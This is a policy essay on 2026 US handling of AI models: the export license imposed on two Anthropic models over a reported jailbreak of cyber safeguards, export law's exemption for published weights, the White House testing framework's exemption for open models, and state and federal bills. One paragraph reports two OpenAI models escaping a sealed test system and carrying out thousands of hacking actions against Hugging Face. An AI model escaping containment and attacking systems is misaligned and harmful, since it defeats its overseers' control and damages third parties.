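The administration acted much more forcefully ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and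 policy institute, called the episode chaotic.

The department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards, according to another article on the legal website Lawfare. The article describes the directive as the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have come first, but BIS abandoned it before companies had to comply. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

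The directive took effect quickly because Anthropic still held the weights. It could not have withdrawn published ones in this way.

The department's reason for acting is also awkward for the policy on open models. A developer can fix a jailbreak in a closed model, but not in copies of an open one that people have already downloaded. The government shut down two closed models over a weakness that open models have permanently. This was consistent at the time, because Anthropic's models were better at hacking than any model people could download. Treating the two differently will become harder to defend as open models catch up, which estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute suggest takes well under a year.

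Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license. According to Lawfare, the company marketed the model on the promise that customers could use it across borders, which was well timed because Washington had just cut off foreign customers' access to an American model.

### Why export law stops at published weights

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the June 12 letter covered both transfers out of the country and releases to foreigners within it. The essay expresses doubt that letting someone use a hosted model is a "release" of technology at all. A customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights.

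Downloading open weights does transfer the technology, but export law generally doesn't control information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This exemption applies regardless of how useful the information would be to an attacker. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rescinded Diffusion Rule also excluded published weights from its one control on AI models.

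Export law can therefore strictly control a closed model that its developer monitors, yet it barely applies to an open model that nobody monitors. The exemption for published information makes more sense for a scientific paper, which adds to what people know, than for a working system that can be retrained to help them act.

There is at least one precedent for an exception. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has kept control over ready-to-use files for 3D-printing guns even when someone posts them online. It could in principle write a similar exception for a narrow class of model weights, such as those of biological models trained on dangerous viruses. That would give a developer a legal reason not to publish. It might also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts have not settled how far the amendment protects publishing weights.

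Even a valid rule would have to apply before publication. After that, copies are on private computers in many countries, and anyone who has one can pass it on without involving the developer. A license requirement also cannot bind a Chinese company that trains a model in China and posts it there. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are things that someone still controls, such as advanced chips, unpublished weights and hosted services.

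Two essays on Just Security, a law and policy website, are more skeptical. One argues that controls on open models would be porous and could reduce US influence. It proposes instead assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable way to release it, which would require the kind of test that federal policy lacks. The other grants that export controls can gain time, but argues that they cannot determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open releases and fine-tuning communities around the world.

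US export control lists include dangerous pathogens and some of the technology for producing them. But Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a company that tests what its model knows about a listed pathogen may produce controlled information, and could then need a license to discuss the results with foreign staff or evaluators. If so, export law could burden careful testing more than it burdens publishing the model.

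### The August exemption

On August 4, administration officials previewed the finished framework to staff from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities, so American open-weight models, including Nvidia's, would be exempt.

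Other reports from the same two days agree. Three people familiar with the policy described the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) added that the text explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The exemption is very likely real, since several newsrooms reported it. But their sources described the same meetings, so the reports are not fully independent, and outsiders cannot check the exact wording.

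Biological capabilities probably do not trigger a review under the framework, though officials may have left themselves room to consider them. The Journal and POLITICO both describe a review of hacking and cybersecurity risks, and neither they nor Axios mention biology. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". A serious ability to help with biological weapons would be a national security risk in any ordinary sense.

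Officials had a recent, well-documented cyber incident to respond to and no equivalent in biology, which helps to explain the emphasis. In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its leading models had escaped a sealed test system and broken into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between July 9 and July 13 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

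Axios also reported that during the 30-day review, companies would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies were to submit a version close to the one they planned to release. Officials would also want to test a fine-tuned version of an open model.

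The exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models. Officials told companies that these would not need American safety tests, according to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), in which the Chinese outlet 观察者网 relays a Bloomberg report. Exempting them was close to inevitable, because the framework depends on cooperation. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The same reasoning does not explain the exemption for Nvidia, Meta or Reflection, American companies that officials could have asked to take part.

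### A reported reversal and four months of silence

The exemption may have been temporary from the start. According to Mitchell's sources, officials said at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models later. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

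There appears to be no public confirmation that officials made the change, and no sign that the White House dropped the idea. The change would have added open models to a cybersecurity testing system. It would not by itself have created a biological test, and a company could still have declined to take part.

The table separates the public record from what unnamed people described.

| Date in 2026 | Development | Basis |
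|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Order on early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Published text |
| June 12 | License requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department letter |
| August 4 | Open-weight models exempt from voluntary testing | Unnamed people, in several outlets |
| August 4 | Officials consider including open models later | Unnamed people |
| August 13 | White House prepares to include frontier-level open models | One outlet's report, relayed by others |
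| September 10 | Framework still unpublished | On-the-record reporting |
| Early November | Administration declines to release information about it | Press report |

CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework. The Information reported the same in early November, in an article titled *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the document, arguing that final agency decisions like this one are public records.

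Officials say they are keeping the document secret for national security reasons and because it is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the program works. In biology, officials could withhold questions about pathogens that could help an attacker and still publish the rule they apply to the answers, which would help developers decide what to release.

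The secrecy also makes it hard to tell who does the testing. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). An evaluator that reports to the White House might find it harder to publish an unwelcome result about an American open model the administration is promoting.

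### Promotion continues

Officials continued to voice support for open models while the testing rules stayed private. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a security conference in Las Vegas in August that the government intended to support American open-source AI. He also warned that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being approved.

The Energy Department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Hedlin describes as promoting open-weight models. He wants the government to build on it by having agencies that need to customize models or run them on their own computers favor secure and capable American open models when they buy. He mentions no biological safety conditions attached to the initiative. Such conditions would suit it, because the department funds biological research and the national laboratories it runs have experience with sensitive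 science. An agency that pays for a model can also set terms for its release without a new law.

Under Hedlin's proposal, the government would promise to pay developers for open-weight models that met set standards for performance and safety, but only on delivery. Total funding would be in the tens of billions of dollars. If the standards included a worst-case biological test, a developer could still publish a model that failed it, but would not be paid. Hedlin does not say what the safety standard should be.

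Support for open models was less visible in longer-term planning. In August, the White House published a national security technology strategy that names 15 critical areas, including AI. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) points out that the 24-page document mentions neither open weights nor open-source software. The omission is weak evidence of a policy change, because the strategy's lists are explicitly not comprehensive and the White House still had to produce a separate AI plan.

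### What California and New York require

State law is more explicit about biological weapons. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way the law lists is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

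SB 53 covers open releases because it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. Before or when a large developer publishes a new model's weights, it must publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The law does not specify a biological test, require the developer to fine-tune the model as an attacker might, or forbid the release of a model with bad results.

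The law's main effect on open weights is indirect. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework says that it will not publish a model above some level of biological ability, California can enforce that promise. But the company chooses the level and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons, and a vague framework gives it less to comply with.

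SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This avoids a weakness in marginal-risk reasoning, because a developer cannot dismiss its model's answers by pointing out that a Chinese open model gives the same ones. Meta's revised policy uses a similar baseline.

SB 53's computing threshold greatly limits which models the law covers. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At the chip's full speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, so a new model trained with that much computing would fall outside the law. The biological model Evo 2 is even further below the threshold. As developers learn to build more capable models with less computing, more open models could become dangerous while staying below the threshold.

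New York came closer to a ban with the version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and it included harm through the creation or use of a biological weapon. Deployment included making a model available for others to modify, so the rule limited the release of open weights, although the legislature left developers, the state and the courts to interpret "unreasonable".

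Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53 and removed the ban, the only provision that would have prohibited a developer from publishing a model. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on published frameworks, transparency reports and safety incident reports, and still names biological weapons. Supporters of the change can argue that companies can comply more easily when two large states have nearly the same rules.

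Congress could also override both laws. In June the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had already joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part. A developer would have to provide its code, training data and weights on request, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

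The sponsors wanted the program to study risks such as loss of control and adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. The second category is broad enough to include biological misuse, though the bill mainly requires developers to take part in testing, not to achieve a particular result. The bill would at least have let the government examine the largest open models before anyone could download them. It has the same computing threshold as SB 53, so it would leave out the same smaller models.

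Three later proposals go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
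- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The power to block an open-weight model is of little use after its weights are published. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, avoids that problem. Evaluators inside a company could also see a model early, but only if the law covers that company.

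Liability fits biological misuse less well. The SAFE AI Act's provision concerns model behavior that nobody intended, whereas a fine-tuned model that someone uses to help make a pathogen is doing what that person wants.

The table compares the main requirements.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Risk framework and report at release | None beyond the developer's own framework |
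| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (New York) | Amended before taking effect | Written safety protocol and safeguards | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Risk framework and report | None beyond the developer's own framework |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Proposal | Participation in federal testing | No deployment without taking part |
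| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Federal evaluations | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Federal approval before release | Government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies | Government could block dangerous models |

A federal power to block "dangerous" models would still need a definition of danger. For biology, the state laws define it by deaths and damage, which is clear after a disaster but hard to apply to a model that nobody has used yet. A regulator would have to express this definition in terms of test results. NTIA left that step to specialists in 2024, and OpenAI kept it private when it judged gpt-oss.

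### The argument over the exemption

More than 200 companies and organizations argued for open models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, less than two weeks before the White House briefing. Signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models.

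The letter argues that open weights let a business choose a model suited to each task, instead of paying frontier prices for everything, and avoid depending on one supplier. It also argues that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would reduce competition or drive innovation abroad.

The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. It therefore favors safeguards tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

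These arguments, like Delangue's defense of GLM-5.2, are much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, which the letter does not mention. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule because the first demonstration could be an epidemic, and people would still have the weights that contributed to it.

The argument from foreign competition is harder to answer. If American developers stop releasing open models, users in other countries will download Chinese ones, and attackers will have access to those too. Hedlin thinks an American withdrawal would increase the risk, because the United States has the researchers and computing power to develop safeguards that are hard to remove, and could spread them through its own releases. He also expects safety standards to be easier to agree on with China if both countries have frontier open models, since each would be accepting comparable limits.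 Otherwise China might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

American leadership in open models would improve safety only if developers found better safeguards and were willing to use them. In the experiments on small models, the best safeguards still failed after a modest amount of fine-tuning. Releasing more capable models in the meantime would give attackers more capable models to retrain.

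The availability of Chinese models is also a better argument for some American releases than for others. A model weaker in biology than Kimi K3 probably adds little to what is already available, but a stronger one would add something new, and officials cannot know which it is unless someone tests it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues against the exemption, noting that it seems to leave out American models from companies such as Meta and Reflection, as well as capable Chinese models that American businesses already use.

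Many arguments for the exemption are arguments against bans. Under the June order, developers could voluntarily give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, and the order expressly ruled out licensing. A developer could let officials test an open model and then publish it regardless of the results. The cost and competition benefits of openness would be delayed by a month at most, and Hedlin's case for American leadership would be unaffected.

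The best reply is that the program may not be voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues it is voluntary "in name only". Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials completed the framework, and Anthropic had already seen how quickly the government could force it to withdraw a product. A small company that publishes its weights for free may be less able to withstand a delay than OpenAI. Fortune reported that, for this reason, the exemption could help companies trying to catch up.

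But that is a reason to make the review quick and its rules public, and the exemption does neither. It may also have made the rules less clear for open developers, some of whom were unsure whether they could submit their models at all, according to Fortune. A company that wanted an official opinion on its model's biological risks before publishing might have had no way to get one under the framework.

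The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions. For open weights, the evidence would have to include a test of the model modified as an attacker might modify it. The exempt developers could run such a test themselves, as OpenAI did in 2025, and could invite CAISI to check the results. The published order neither prohibits nor requires this, and a developer that skips the test can release its model sooner.
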